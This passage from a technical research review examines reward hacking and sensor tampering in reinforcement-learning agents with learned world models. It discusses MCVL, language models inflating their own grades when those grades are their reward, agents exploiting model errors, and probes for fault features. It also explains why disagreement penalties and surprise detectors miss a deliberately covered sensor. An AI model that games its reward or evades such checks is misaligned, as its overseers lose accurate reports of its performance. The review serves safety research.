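The ordinary learners hacked the reward, while MCVL's true performance was comparable to the oracle's in all seven tasks. The frozen reward model did as well in five of them, so clean pretraining data was enough for those tasks and MCVL's forecasting added little. Forecasting clearly helped in Absent Supervisor, where nine of the ten runs with a frozen model ended below the oracle's worst run. In one Ant run, the policy exploited errors in the frozen model, and true performance collapsed while the model predicted a return well beyond what the Ant could earn by running as intended. Observed reward across the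 frozen model's Ant runs was also about 2.7 times MCVL's, so the model's errors seem to have overlapped with the sensor fault.

Tomato Watering is the most informative of the seven for a camera like the cleaning robot's. The frozen reward model had trained in a garden without a bucket, so it had never received a false reading. The agent that learned from its predictions still got a high observed reward and a low true reward, probably because any model that has learned to predict reward from views will predict high reward for a view full of watered tomatoes. A reward model can therefore predict high reward at a sensor fault before it has any data from the fault.

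For the same reason, MCVL's usual check failed in this garden. The check worked only when the researchers gave it a "non-delusional" model of the environment, which tracked which tomatoes were really wet. They compare this to someone in a virtual-reality headset who still knows where they are standing. In effect, the researchers supplied the distinction between real and apparent success by hand, whereas a learned world model would have to represent it on its own.

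In the other tasks, the checks mostly ran in the real simulator too. Only Box Moving used a learned model of the dynamics instead, a small network trained on 50 episodes of random actions. MCVL still matched the oracle there. MCVL only needs the model to rank hacking below honest behaviour, which is easier than predicting every detail.

The method takes a lot of computation. With the default gridworld settings, a single check takes 10,000 training updates, as many as the whole training run after pretraining. The method is practical only because most experiences don't trigger a check. Training took 1.8 times as long for Reacher, 3 times for Ant and 4.2 times for HalfCheetah. Versions that used less computation did worse. An agent that discarded every surprising experience lost useful information and never reached the best policy, and one that stored suspicious experiences with a large penalty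 made its own forecasts less reliable.

MCVL also needs pretraining. Without it, MCVL did no better than the ordinary learner, although 300 steps were enough in Box Moving. The check was also weaker when the real task differed from pretraining. In Absent Supervisor, detection was less consistent when the researchers displayed ten supervisors instead of one, a purely visual change. If the reward model already assigns high reward to the wrong behavior, as it might in a boat race where every boost earns points, MCVL has no basis for rejecting a policy that keeps collecting boosts.

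An alternative is to keep the agent's behaviour close to that of a known safe policy. The team calculated whether the oracle's policy would rank above both the safe policy and the hacking policy at any strength of this constraint. In Rocks and Diamonds, no strength worked for any run, because a constraint tight enough to stop the hacking also ruled out the oracle's improvement over the safe policy. In Absent Supervisor, some strength worked for 40% to 100% of runs, depending mainly on how the team turned the learned action values into policies.

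### Language models that mark their own work

An agent that writes its own reward has the simplest possible sensor fault. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, first prove when exploiting such a fault is optimal. Suppose that observed rewards lie between 0 and 1, that a manipulating action $a_w$ always yields 1 and is always available, and that honest actions yield at most $r_{\text{task}}<1$ on average. Repeating $a_w$ forever then earns $1/(1-\gamma)$, the highest possible return. An honest action earns at most $r_{\text{task}}$ now and the highest possible return afterwards, so

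$$Q^*(s,a_w)-Q^*(s,a)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\Big(r_{\text{task}}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big)=1-r_{\text{task}}>0$$

An agent gains more from manipulation the worse it is at the task. The cleaning robot doesn't quite meet these conditions, because a clean room also gives it the full 1 point per step, and covering the lens only gets it that reward sooner.

The experiment used two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, trained to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and write one-sentence news summaries. In the *Selfgrade* condition, the model answered, graded itself between 0 and 1 and received that grade as its reward. In the *Honest* condition, it also graded itself, but its reward was an external score. In the *Control* condition, it received the external score and gave no grade. Training ran for 500 rounds using a policy gradient. Neither model had a separate world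 model.

When Llama summarised news with its own grade as the reward, the observed reward rose to about 0.95 while the external score stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the Control condition. Grade inflation, the average self-grade minus the average external score, reached 0.92 for summaries but only about 0.20 for film reviews. In arithmetic, Mistral inflated its grades while keeping an accuracy of 0.75.

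A model might overrate itself without any incentive, so the Honest condition serves as the baseline. Inflation there was already about 0.55 for summaries, so linking grades to reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the 0.92. Some of the remaining 0.55 may come from the external score, ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference summary and can be low even for a good summary that uses different words. The comparison between conditions avoids that problem because all of them use the same score.

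The result shows that ordinary training can find this kind of fault quickly. It provides little evidence about whether a model would discover a hidden fault, because Africa and Ting made the manipulating action part of the required output. A model could learn to write higher grades without learning why they increased its reward.

### Planted faults in agents with a learned world model

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published experiment that gives a Dreamer or MuZero agent a faulty reward sensor and tracks both observed and true reward. MCVL's run with learned dynamics in Box Moving comes closest, but its agent chose actions with a value function and used the learned model only to check new experiences.

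The missing experiment matters because the behaviour of model-free agents can't show whether an agent would plan a route to a fault it had never reached. The existing experiments measured rewards and actions, and sometimes examined a model's written reasoning, but they did not probe the networks' activations for a fault feature.

*TrojanWorld* (2026) describes attacks on DreamerV3, R2-Dreamer (a related agent), and TD-MPC2, which plans with its model whenever it acts. The attacker alters only the world model, not the policy or planner. One of the attacks used for comparison trains the reward head to predict high reward for a chosen action whenever a trigger is present. The reward from the real sensor does not increase, so the error is in the model rather than the sensor. Such an error could redirect TD-MPC2, which compares plans by predicted reward. A frozen DreamerV3 actor chooses its actions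 from the latent state without using the reward head, so the attack could affect it only by changing that state.

*World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) describes a test that changed the environment rather than the reward sensor. The researchers trained DreamerV3 on simulated tasks such as walking, then abruptly altered the simulation and compared the model's predictions with what happened. The two matched closely under normal conditions, and the researchers used growing errors in predicted observations and rewards as a warning. The method could probably also detect a cover over a camera lens the first time it appeared. But if the agent kept learning with the cover in place, its model would learn to predict the dark frames and the rewards that follow them, and the warning would disappear while the lens was still covered.

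## Dreamer-style agents and robots trained inside learned simulators

Researchers have often seen agents exploit errors in their own world models. The reward sensor works correctly in these cases, but they show how easily a policy trained on imagined rollouts ends up in states where its model overestimates reward.

### Fireballs that disappear

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) reported the best-known early case. Its agent had to survive in a room from the video game Doom while monsters shot fireballs at it. The agent earned a point for each time step it survived, up to 2,100, and an average score above 750 counted as solving the task. Two networks learned a copy of the game from 10,000 episodes of random play. One compressed each frame into 64 numbers, and the other predicted the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. A controller with only 1,088 parameters then trained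 entirely inside this copy. Because the reward was for survival, the prediction of death served as the reward head.

In early runs, the controller learned to move in a way that kept the monsters in the simulated game from firing during some rollouts. If a fireball did begin to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually fails because it visits states far from the training data, where the model is wrong. They add that the controller received the predicting network's hidden state, which is like giving a player access to the game engine's memory as well as the screen. DreamerV3's actor similarly chooses actions from the latent state.

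A temperature setting controlled how random the copy was. At each step the network assigned probabilities to several possible continuations, and at a low temperature it almost always followed the most likely one. With the temperature at 0.1, the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. Policies trained in this version usually got a perfect 2,100 there but did worse than random play in the real game, because they had never needed to learn to dodge. An overoptimistic model can therefore ruin a policy even if training never leads the policy to exploit a specific error.

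At a higher temperature, the fireballs moved less predictably and the agent sometimes died for no visible reason. The final agent scored about 900 in this harder copy of the game and about 1,100 in the real game. Randomness helps because a trick that relies on one precise error stops working when the copy behaves slightly differently each time. However, too much randomness makes the copy unrealistic.

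The same remedy could backfire with the cleaning robot, because covering the lens is a short, reliable plan and noise would do more damage to the longer plan of cleaning. Suppose that noise in the robot's model makes each step fail one time in ten. The two steps for covering the lens would then both work 81% of the time, while the eight steps for cleaning would all work only 43% of the time.

### Imagined reward in DreamerV3

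In *When the World Model Lies*, Khassanov (2026) measured overprediction in DreamerV3 on AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot must find its way through a maze and reward is very rare. The figures below are averages over five training runs.

| Environment steps | Imagined reward | Reward in replayed experience | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.000 | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.65 |
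| 300,000 | 0.80 | 0.012 | 0.22 |
| 500,000 | 1.50 | 0.030 | 0.15 |

At 500,000 steps, the imagined reward was 50 times the reward in the agent's recorded experience. The ratio was already 50 at 100,000 steps, so mainly the absolute difference grew. The return in evaluation stayed below 0.05, which rules out the harmless explanation that the policy had just improved and could now earn more than it had in old recordings.

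Rare reward probably contributes to the gap because the reward head has few examples of success to learn from, so its output in most latent states depends on how it generalises. The actor then moves towards states where that output is too high. If the robot can't reach those states in the real maze, it never collects the experience that would correct the prediction. Khassanov found that the gap stayed below 0.05 in a version of the maze with frequent reward.

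Khassanov also proposes using the KL divergence in the table as an early warning. It measures how much the model's latent code changes once the model receives the actual observation, and it fell about 50,000 steps before the reward gap opened, with a correlation of −0.91. This is weak evidence, because both quantities change steadily during training, and the six averages that Khassanov tabulates correlate at about −0.86 with no time lag. An accurate model of a familiar maze would also have a low divergence.

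Khassanov suggests three remedies: strengthening the dynamics loss when the divergence drops below 0.5, penalising rewards on which several reward heads disagree, and replaying experiences with badly predicted rewards more often. Khassanov uses a model to project that together they would shrink the gap about 14-fold, but experiments to test this were still under way. The first remedy may not work, because DreamerV3's standard loss replaces any divergence below 1 with 1, so a larger weight on that term would have no effect at 0.5. Without this floor, a larger weight would push the divergence even lower.

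In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) compared imagination with reality more directly. They trained Dreamer-type agents on four simulated movement tasks, let each trained policy act in imagination for 50 steps, and then carried out the same actions in the actual environment. The models systematically overestimated the reward, although their predictions were accurate when they could update the latent state from each new image. These tasks give reward frequently, so frequent reward doesn't prevent overestimation in general. It may only keep the average imagined reward close to the average recorded reward, the two quantities Khassanov compared.

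Berger and colleagues suggest that familiar latent states act as attractors. By the end of training, most of an agent's experience comes from a policy that is good at the task, so the states most familiar to its model are mostly successful ones. An imagined rollout that starts from an unusual state, such as with the walker off balance, tends to drift back towards these states even if the real body would have fallen over. The evidence for this drift is a set of plots from the best run on each task, which the researchers call observations rather than definitive findings. If they are right, the overestimate exists before the actor begins to exploit it, and training on imagined rollouts then reinforces whatever actions preceded it.

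### Strong players with weak models

An agent can be good at a task even if its world model is a poor simulator. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, reproduced five agents that learn Pong from images, then froze each one's final world model. They trained a policy from scratch inside each frozen model, using that agent's own learning method, and tested it in the real game. Scores range from −21, for losing every point, to 21.

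| Agent | Original policy | New policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

The new policies did much worse for every agent tested. Each agent had only one training run, but the drop appeared in most of the 26 games of the Atari100K benchmark, which allows agents about 100,000 steps of play. The new policy scored lower in 23 games for DreamerV3, 22 each for TWISTER and Simulus, and all 26 for STORM. DIAMOND required too much compute to include.

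To find out what was wrong, Lu and colleagues had an unrelated Pong policy play inside the frozen models. The ball disappeared or reversed for no reason, a paddle vanished, and one model stopped responding properly to actions. Rollouts from the agents' original policies had looked consistent because each policy had developed together with its model and mostly kept to situations the model handled well. A new policy's low score in the real game doesn't establish that it exploited false rewards, because it may have learned to hit a ball that doesn't move like the real one.

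During normal training, an agent keeps playing the real game and its model keeps learning from the results. Lu and colleagues suspected that this correction explains why an agent can play well despite a weak model, so they froze the models at earlier stages while the policies went on learning. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, TWISTER was affected less, Simulus didn't get worse, and STORM showed no consistent pattern. Continual correction therefore accounts for part of the difference between the original and new policies.

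Giving the ball more weight in training also helped. The ball covers only a few pixels, so leaving it out barely changes an ordinary image loss. The researchers added a loss for errors in the pixels around the ball and trained the models on a fixed set of recordings. In a common test where policies learned directly from the generated images, the average score rose from −19.2 to −13.4 for DreamerV3's model and from −9.6 to −1.0 for DIAMOND's. STORM's stayed at −21 because its main problem was how it responded to actions.

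A model may also miss something that no single image shows. Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026), in *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, tested whether a DreamerV3 model of a simulated two-legged walker took account of friction. They varied the friction of the ground from 0.1 to 1.7, gave the model five observations at each setting and had it imagine the next 64 steps. The trained policy's real reward fell from about 650 at a friction of 0.5 to about 200 at 0.1, where the walker could no longer keep up its gait. For each rollout, they calculated

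$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big\lVert \hat x_{t+1} - \mathrm{kin}(\hat x_t)\big\rVert^2$$

where $\hat x_t$ is the walker's height and vertical speed, and $\mathrm{kin}(\hat x_t)$ is what they would be one step later if the motion simply continued. In the real environment, this quantity rose on slippery ground, with a slope against friction of −0.22 on logarithmic scales. In imagination the slope was −0.009, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Schäfer and colleagues conclude that the model continues familiar patterns of movement without representing the forces behind them.

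The measurement may not be sensitive enough to support that conclusion. In the real environment, slippery ground raised the quantity by only about 0.00004, while its average in imagination was 0.0026, about 65 times as large. A model that reproduced the effect of friction perfectly could still produce a flat line, because its other errors would hide the difference. The researchers also acknowledge that five observations, which cover less than one stride, may be too few to reveal how slippery the ground is. The quantity also does not measure imagined reward. The result is consistent with a model that predicts good walking on ice, but it is weaker evidence of overpredicted reward than the comparison by Berger and colleagues.

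### Simulated failures that look like successes

These errors have serious consequences in robots. Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Practising on a real robot is slow, so several teams now train these models inside a video generator that predicts what the camera would see after each action.

*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how a failed grasp can earn reward in this setup. Suppose the policy closes the gripper slightly to one side of a banana. The generator predicts a few frames at a time, starting from its own earlier predictions, so a small error in the banana's position can grow until the video shows the banana in the gripper. A separate network, trained to recognise success, gives a reward of 1 for each predicted frame where it puts the probability of success at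 0.5 or higher. The policy therefore earns reward for a movement that would have missed, and training makes that movement more likely. As the policy changes, it also tries actions that were rare in the generator's training data, for which the predictions are less reliable.

WoVR counters this in three ways. The generator always receives the real first frame of the episode alongside its recent predictions, which keeps the scene from drifting, and it trains on slightly noisy frames so that errors in its earlier predictions affect later ones less. Some imagined rollouts start from recorded moments shortly before the point where the task usually succeeds or fails, so the generator has fewer frames to predict before the outcome. Finally, the team collects new episodes with the improved policy and retrains the generator on them.

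The researchers tested the policies on two real robot arms, with 30 trials for each of three tasks per arm. On a Franka arm, average success rose from 51.1% to 80.0%. On the less precise AgileX Piper, it rose from 15.5% to 28.9%. WMPO, an earlier method that trains in a video model without these precautions, reached 64.5% on the Franka and 18.9% on the Piper. Training inside a flawed simulator can be useful, even though most attempts on the Piper still failed.

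Retraining the generator helped more when the new data came from the improved policy. Jiang and colleagues compared several versions on two sets of simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. With 1,500 episodes from the original policy, average success was 75.8%. Adding 1,000 episodes from the same policy raised it to 77.5%, while adding 1,000 from the improved policy instead raised it to 82.5%. In the training curves, success in imagination kept rising while real success lagged behind, but the gap narrowed after the generator had learned from the improved policy's episodes.

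Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, instead reduce the reward for video that looks unreliable. They generated video from recorded actions and compared it with what the camera had actually filmed, using four measures of appearance, depth, motion and image quality. This gave each clip a hallucination score between 0 and 1. Another network learned to predict the score from the generated clip, the actions and two reference images, because no real footage exists for an imagined rollout. During policy training, the reward becomes

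$$\hat R = (1-\alpha H)\,R$$

where $R$ is the original reward, $H$ is the predicted hallucination score and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The reduction can have less effect than the formula suggests, because HaWMPO compares the reward for each imagined attempt with the others in its group. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training favours the attempt. Suppose a group of eight contains seven failures and one false success with a score of 0.8. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the false success earns 0.76 instead of 1, but its advantage is about 2.47 either way because the division cancels the reduction. The penalty matters only if the group also contains a more reliable success. If one of the failures were instead a reliable success with the full reward of 1, the advantages would be about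 1.89 for the reliable success and 1.31 for the false one.

On three sets of LIBERO tasks, HaWMPO raised average success from 48.7% to 63.7%. A reduced version of WoVR, which never retrained its generator, reached 60.9%. Chen and colleagues also ran 20 trials of each of two tasks on a real G1 robot. HaWMPO succeeded in 32 of the 40 trials (80.0%), compared with 27 (67.5%) for the original policy and 29 for WoVR. With so few trials, the difference between HaWMPO and WoVR could easily be chance.

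Both methods also use a network to recognise success, and that network could have a real sensor fault. If it misclassified a banana held just above the plate as lying on it, the policy would learn to hold the banana there. This would happen even with a perfect video generator, because real footage would get the same wrong score. In these experiments, the success rates on physical robots would have exposed such a policy, since they didn't depend on the network's output.

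### What new experience corrects

The Doom agent dies when it tries to extinguish a fireball in the real game, and a model that learns from the episode will predict more accurately. But when the cleaning robot covers its camera lens, it receives the reward its model predicted, so learning from the episode only reinforces that prediction.

Some numbers make the difference clearer. Suppose the robot has five reward heads, and that it has never tried either spinning on the spot or covering the lens. For each action, three of the heads predict 1 point and two predict 0. A standard precaution is to subtract a penalty for disagreement:

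$$\tilde r = \operatorname{mean}_k(\hat r_k) - \lambda\,\operatorname{std}_k(\hat r_k)$$

where $k$ numbers the heads and $\lambda$, here 1, sets how cautious the robot is. Now let the robot try each action 20 times with the floor dirty. After each try, every head moves a tenth of the way towards the reward the camera actually gives, which is 0 for spinning and 1 for the covered lens.

| Action | Average prediction before | With penalty | Average prediction after 20 tries | With penalty |
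|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Covering the lens | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

At first the penalty discourages both actions equally, because the heads disagree about anything unfamiliar. A cautious robot might therefore avoid a sensor fault it has never encountered. But after 20 tries, the false prediction about spinning has nearly disappeared, and the model has almost fully learned the correct prediction about the lens. If the heads still disagree a little about cleaning, which involves more varied situations, the penalty is now lower for covering the lens than for cleaning.

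The same logic applies to other cautious methods. *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models* (Parmar, 2026) lists three for agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings. MOPO subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the reward, MOReL penalises rollouts that leave the known part of the environment, and COMBO makes value estimates conservative without calculating uncertainty explicitly. All three are meant to keep a policy close to its data. They could protect the robot if the recordings contained no covered lens, but they would not discourage it from exploiting a fault that occurred often in the recordings.

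Disagreement can miss even errors in the model. Berger and colleagues trained five extra networks to predict the next latent state and compared their disagreement with the model's actual errors. Disagreement was high when a rollout started in an unfamiliar state. As the rollout drifted towards familiar states, disagreement fell to normal levels while the predicted body positions moved further from the real ones. A penalty based on disagreement would therefore miss much of the error that builds up over a long rollout. Models that predict joint positions and speeds directly, without a latent state, usually become less accurate and more uncertain as a rollout goes on. HaWMPO's score doesn't rely on disagreement because it is learned from real footage, but it would not flag an accurate video of a covered lens.

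Fresh data is the most direct remedy for an inaccurate model. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) attributes hallucination to gaps in data coverage and uses predicted hallucination to decide where to collect more. Its method needed as few as 50 real trajectories to adapt a trained model to a new environment. Data doesn't always help, though. Schäfer and colleagues also tested a walker trained on the full range of friction, and its imagined movements still didn't vary measurably with friction. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that some exploitable error is almost unavoidable, so more data can make such errors smaller or rarer but can't be expected to eliminate them.

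Data collection guided by prediction errors would stop too early to expose a sensor fault, because the robot soon predicts the covered lens's readings correctly. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, 2026) uses surprise to reject noisy readings from faulty sensors, which kept DreamerV3 more stable in driving simulations. The method suits a sensor that fails unexpectedly, but a cover the robot puts on deliberately would cause little surprise. Detecting that fault requires an independent check, such as the camera in the doorway.

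### Whether a world model makes reward hacking easier

Parmar argues that world models make reward hacking easier because an agent can discover shortcuts in imagination before trying them. The argument combines two different problems, sensor faults and errors in the world model. Parmar refers to agents with accurate models, but the paper's main example is a hypothetical robot with an inaccurate one. The robot repeats a useless movement because its reward head wrongly predicts that the movement completes the task.

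The scenario resembles what Khassanov measured, and the Doom agent is a real example of a policy that found false rewards in its model. These cases provide little evidence about whether an accurate model helps an agent find a sensor fault. A model might even delay the discovery if it predicts no reward for covering the lens, since the robot would then have less reason to try it.

Parmar's own experiments measure how far a small disturbance in one observation spreads through a model's later states, and they address neither problem. In a small recurrent network with random weights, the resulting error after one step was 2.26 times as large as in a comparison network without memory. By the fifth step, the ratio had fallen to 0.02. A version with random latent states had a ratio of 0.65 after one step, and a DreamerV3 model intended for debugging, given artificial observations, had a ratio of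 0.026. In the small network, the disturbance changed the total reward over 30 steps by less than 0.001, from a baseline of about −0.51.

These results concern attacks on a model's input. No agent learned to seek reward or had a faulty reward sensor to exploit. Parmar warns against applying the figure of 2.26 to full-scale world models and says the paper's claims about deceptive and misgeneralised goals are theoretical. Researchers could test the argument about reward hacking directly by training agents with and without world models on the same faulty sensor and comparing how much real experience each needs before it starts to exploit the fault.

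## What probes find inside world models and reward models

An accurate reward head will predict about 1 for a covered lens whether the model represents the cover separately from a clean floor or treats the two as the same. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to examine the reward head's input activations.

### Reading activations and changing them

Let $h$ be the list of activations at one point in a network, and let $y$ be a quantity of interest, such as the position of a ball. A linear probe estimates it as

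$$\hat y = w\cdot h + b$$

The researcher fits $w$ and $b$ on examples where $y$ is known, then tests the probe on new examples. For numerical quantities the usual score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y-\hat y)^2}{\sum (y-\bar y)^2}$$

where $\bar y$ is the average of $y$. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that always guesses the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

An accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the quantity being probed. Suppose the cleaning robot's latent state contains a number $n$, which is 1 when no dirt is in view, and a number $c$, which is 1 when the lens is covered. If the reward head computes $\hat r = 1\cdot n + 0\cdot c$, a probe can read $c$ perfectly even though $c$ has no effect on $\hat r$. The probe may also be detecting something that always accompanied the cover in its training data, such as darkness, rather than the cover itself.

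Researchers find out what the network uses by changing its activations and watching the output. Ablation sets some activations to zero or to their average. Steering adds a multiple $\alpha$ of a direction, so that $h' = h + \alpha \hat w$, where $\hat w$ is often a probe's weights scaled to length 1. Activation patching copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. In the robot's case, changing $n$ would change the predicted reward, but changing $c$ would not. A large edit can disrupt a network just by producing activations that never occur in normal use, so a good experiment compares the edit with random edits of the same size and checks that it changed the intended behaviour and little else.

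A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It learns to rebuild activations from a large set of fixed directions $d_i$, using only a few at a time:

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b$$

Here $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and $b$ is again a constant. Researchers look at which inputs activate each feature and guess what it represents. The reconstruction always loses some information, so substituting it for $h$ can itself alter behaviour. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes a method for avoiding this problem in robot policies. The method multiplies the chosen features by a factor, decodes the features before and after the change, and adds only the difference to $h$. A factor of 0 removes a feature and a factor above 1 amplifies it.

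### Object positions in models of Breakout and Pong

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two world models of the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS compresses each image into 16 codes and predicts the next codes with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. DIAMOND generates the next image by gradually removing noise. Zhang collected activations for 10,000 frames per game and took the true positions and scores from the game's memory. These are the $R^2$ values for linear probes on Breakout, at the best layer of each model:

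| Input to the probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A probe can read the paddle and the score directly from the pixels, so those results are almost no evidence of what the models learned. For the ball's position, a linear probe on pixels did worse than guessing the average, so the models must have put that position into a more accessible form. In Pong, where the picture is simpler, the probes read the ball's position with an $R^2$ of 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND. Most of this information is available before IRIS predicts anything, since a probe on the part that compresses the image already reads the ball's horizontal position in Breakout with an $R^2$ of 0.83.

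Like the score, the darkness of a covered lens is obvious in the raw image, so finding it in a latent state would be unsurprising. The dirt under the cover is a better target for a probe because the current image doesn't show it.

Zhang also steered the sixth of the ten transformer layers in IRIS along the probe directions and used KL divergence to measure how far the predicted codes moved from the original prediction. Larger shifts produced larger changes, with a correlation of 0.97 for the ball's horizontal and vertical positions and for the paddle. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations. The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because for small changes KL divergence normally grows with the square of the shift in any direction, and evenly spaced values starting at zero have a correlation of about 0.97 with their squares. Zhang reports no comparison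 with random directions, and KL divergence doesn't show whether the predicted ball moved to the place the edit specified. A more interesting result is that, at the largest shift, moving along the paddle direction changed the predictions about 16 times as much as moving along a ball direction.

### Edits that have to produce a particular future

Liu and Chen (2026) set a much stricter standard in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*. Their world model predicts how two discs move and collide in a box, and holds its memory in 192 numbers. They created pairs of histories that were identical until one disc's velocity changed in one of them. They then compared the model's memory across the pairs and found a few directions that carried the change. Finally, they fitted a formula that takes the discs' current state and the requested velocity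 and returns the edit to make along those directions.

The researchers applied the edit once and let the model run for 12 steps without observations or further corrections. When the edit changed one component of velocity, four directions were enough to produce the requested future. These edits outperformed no edit, random edits and edits aimed at the wrong target in enough newly trained models to meet the two-out-of-three replication rule that the researchers had set beforehand. Edits to a disc's position failed the specificity checks.

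A follow-up, *Compact but Moving* (Chen and Liu, 2026), found that such an edit mostly leaves its original four directions within one step. In three trained models, the typical share of the edit's squared size remaining in those directions was between 0.8% and 13.7%, but the edit continued to affect the predicted future. Carrying the four directions forward through the model's own dynamics gave new directions that captured 87% to 97% of the squared size. If a robot's model behaves similarly, a probe trained only on data from the moment the cover goes on could miss the cover one step later, so the researcher would need training examples from many points after the event.

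Probes can also give a misleadingly good impression of a model's predictions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, planned with an exact simulator of a pole balanced on a cart, then added noise to its transitions. Probes still read the state perfectly while the reward fell. For learned models, the paper compares the latent state that a model predicts $H$ steps ahead, $\hat z_H$, with the one it computes from the real observations, $z_H$:

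$$\mathrm{LRC}(H) = R^2(z_H, \hat z_H)$$

On three simple control tasks, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high reward even when their consistency was very low, sometimes just a few steps ahead. Probes on models trained from images generally decoded positions well and velocities less accurately.

Only the first state of each imagined rollout in DreamerV3 comes from a real image. A fault feature that appears only when the encoder receives a real image could therefore have influenced the actor's choice at the first step of a rollout, but not at later steps. Researchers looking for such a feature would have to apply the probe to imagined rollouts as well.

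### Memory and forgetting in DreamerV3

After the robot covers its lens, only its memory can hold information about the floor. In *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, Sobotka (2025) looked for the parts of the network that store and use memory. Sobotka extracted circuits, which are small subnetworks that can do a task by themselves, and the smallest kept full performance with 0.16% of the original parameters. Sobotka then used the circuits to edit the trained agent's behaviour, with an average success rate of 90%.

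The edits are good evidence that the circuits matter. The 0.16% figure is harder to interpret, because applying the same circuits as masks to undertrained models improved them. Selecting parameters can therefore add ability as well as reveal existing ability, and a circuit sufficient for a task may not be the one the full network uses.

Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, examined what happens to a DreamerV3 agent's reward predictions when its behaviour changes. The agent learned four small grid-world tasks in sequence, and its world model kept training on recordings from all of them. The agent nevertheless lost one of the early tasks, in which it had to cross a room through a gap in a wall. On a scale where 0.6 counted as a pass, it ended at 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25 in three runs. To see whether the reward head had forgotten the task too, Nijjer calculated

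$$D = \text{mean predicted reward at successful steps} - \text{mean predicted reward at steps that paid nothing}$$

At the end of training, $D$ was 0.99, 1.06 and 1.01 times its value just after the agent learned the task. The reward head also worked on the failing agent's recent episodes, where $D$ was 0.87, and it predicted no false reward when the agent failed.

Nijjer then froze the world model and tried to restore the lost skill using only imagined rollouts. DreamerV3's usual actor training failed in all three runs, though one reached 0.84 before falling back to 0.38. Training the actor to imitate the best quarter of its imagined attempts restored the skill in all three, within 2,000 to 7,500 updates and without new experience.

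So an accurate reward prediction does not necessarily show up in behaviour, at least in agents of this size. A robot that no longer covers its lens may still have a world model that predicts reward for doing so. Further training inside that model could bring the habit back, even if the robot never covered the real lens in the meantime.

The experiment also revealed false optimism in the rule for scoring imagined attempts, a fault that inspecting the reward head alone would have missed. In a task with lava, 99.7% of imagined attempts ended within the 15-step rollout, but the original rule kept counting predicted reward and value after the end. In 10% to 38% of the attempts it selected for imitation, the agent had walked into the lava. A rule that discounted later steps by the probability of reaching them had the opposite fault in longer tasks, because it ranked wandering attempts with a high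 value estimate above attempts that reached the goal. Nijjer's final rule ranks any attempt with enough predicted reward above every attempt that has only a promising value estimate.

Probes are also difficult to use because the latent codes shift during training. Nijjer froze an actor that had mastered one task, then let the world model learn another without the old recordings. The actor's scores fell to 0.0, 0.0 and 0.07 because the codes it received no longer meant the same thing. Keeping the old recordings preserved what the model could predict, but the codes still drifted and frozen readouts got worse. A probe is also a frozen readout, so one used to monitor a learning agent would need repeated retraining.

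### Sorting latent variables by control and reward

Some world models organise their latent state in advance, which might make a fault easier to find. Jha, Lukas and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDreamer*, took a pretrained model in the style of Dreamer 4 and re-encoded its description of each image into four groups:

| | Relevant to reward | Irrelevant to reward |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can control it | $Z^{AR}$ | $Z^{A\bar R}$ |
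| The agent can't control it | $Z^{\bar A R}$ | $Z^{\bar A\bar R}$ |

Only the networks that compute the controllable groups receive the agent's last action. A reward predictor takes only $Z^{AR}$ and $Z^{\bar A R}$ as input. A decoder uses all four groups to rebuild the original description. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a tenth of the error in predicted reward.

Jha and colleagues tested the separation by rendering the same episodes with two different backgrounds, keeping the simulated events and rewards identical. In two tasks, 79% and 74% of the resulting change appeared in the groups meant to be irrelevant to reward, compared with 44% and 46% in the corresponding half of the original description. Planning also improved slightly, from an average score of 0.175 to 0.199 on ten familiar tasks, where 0 is random play and 1 is expert play.

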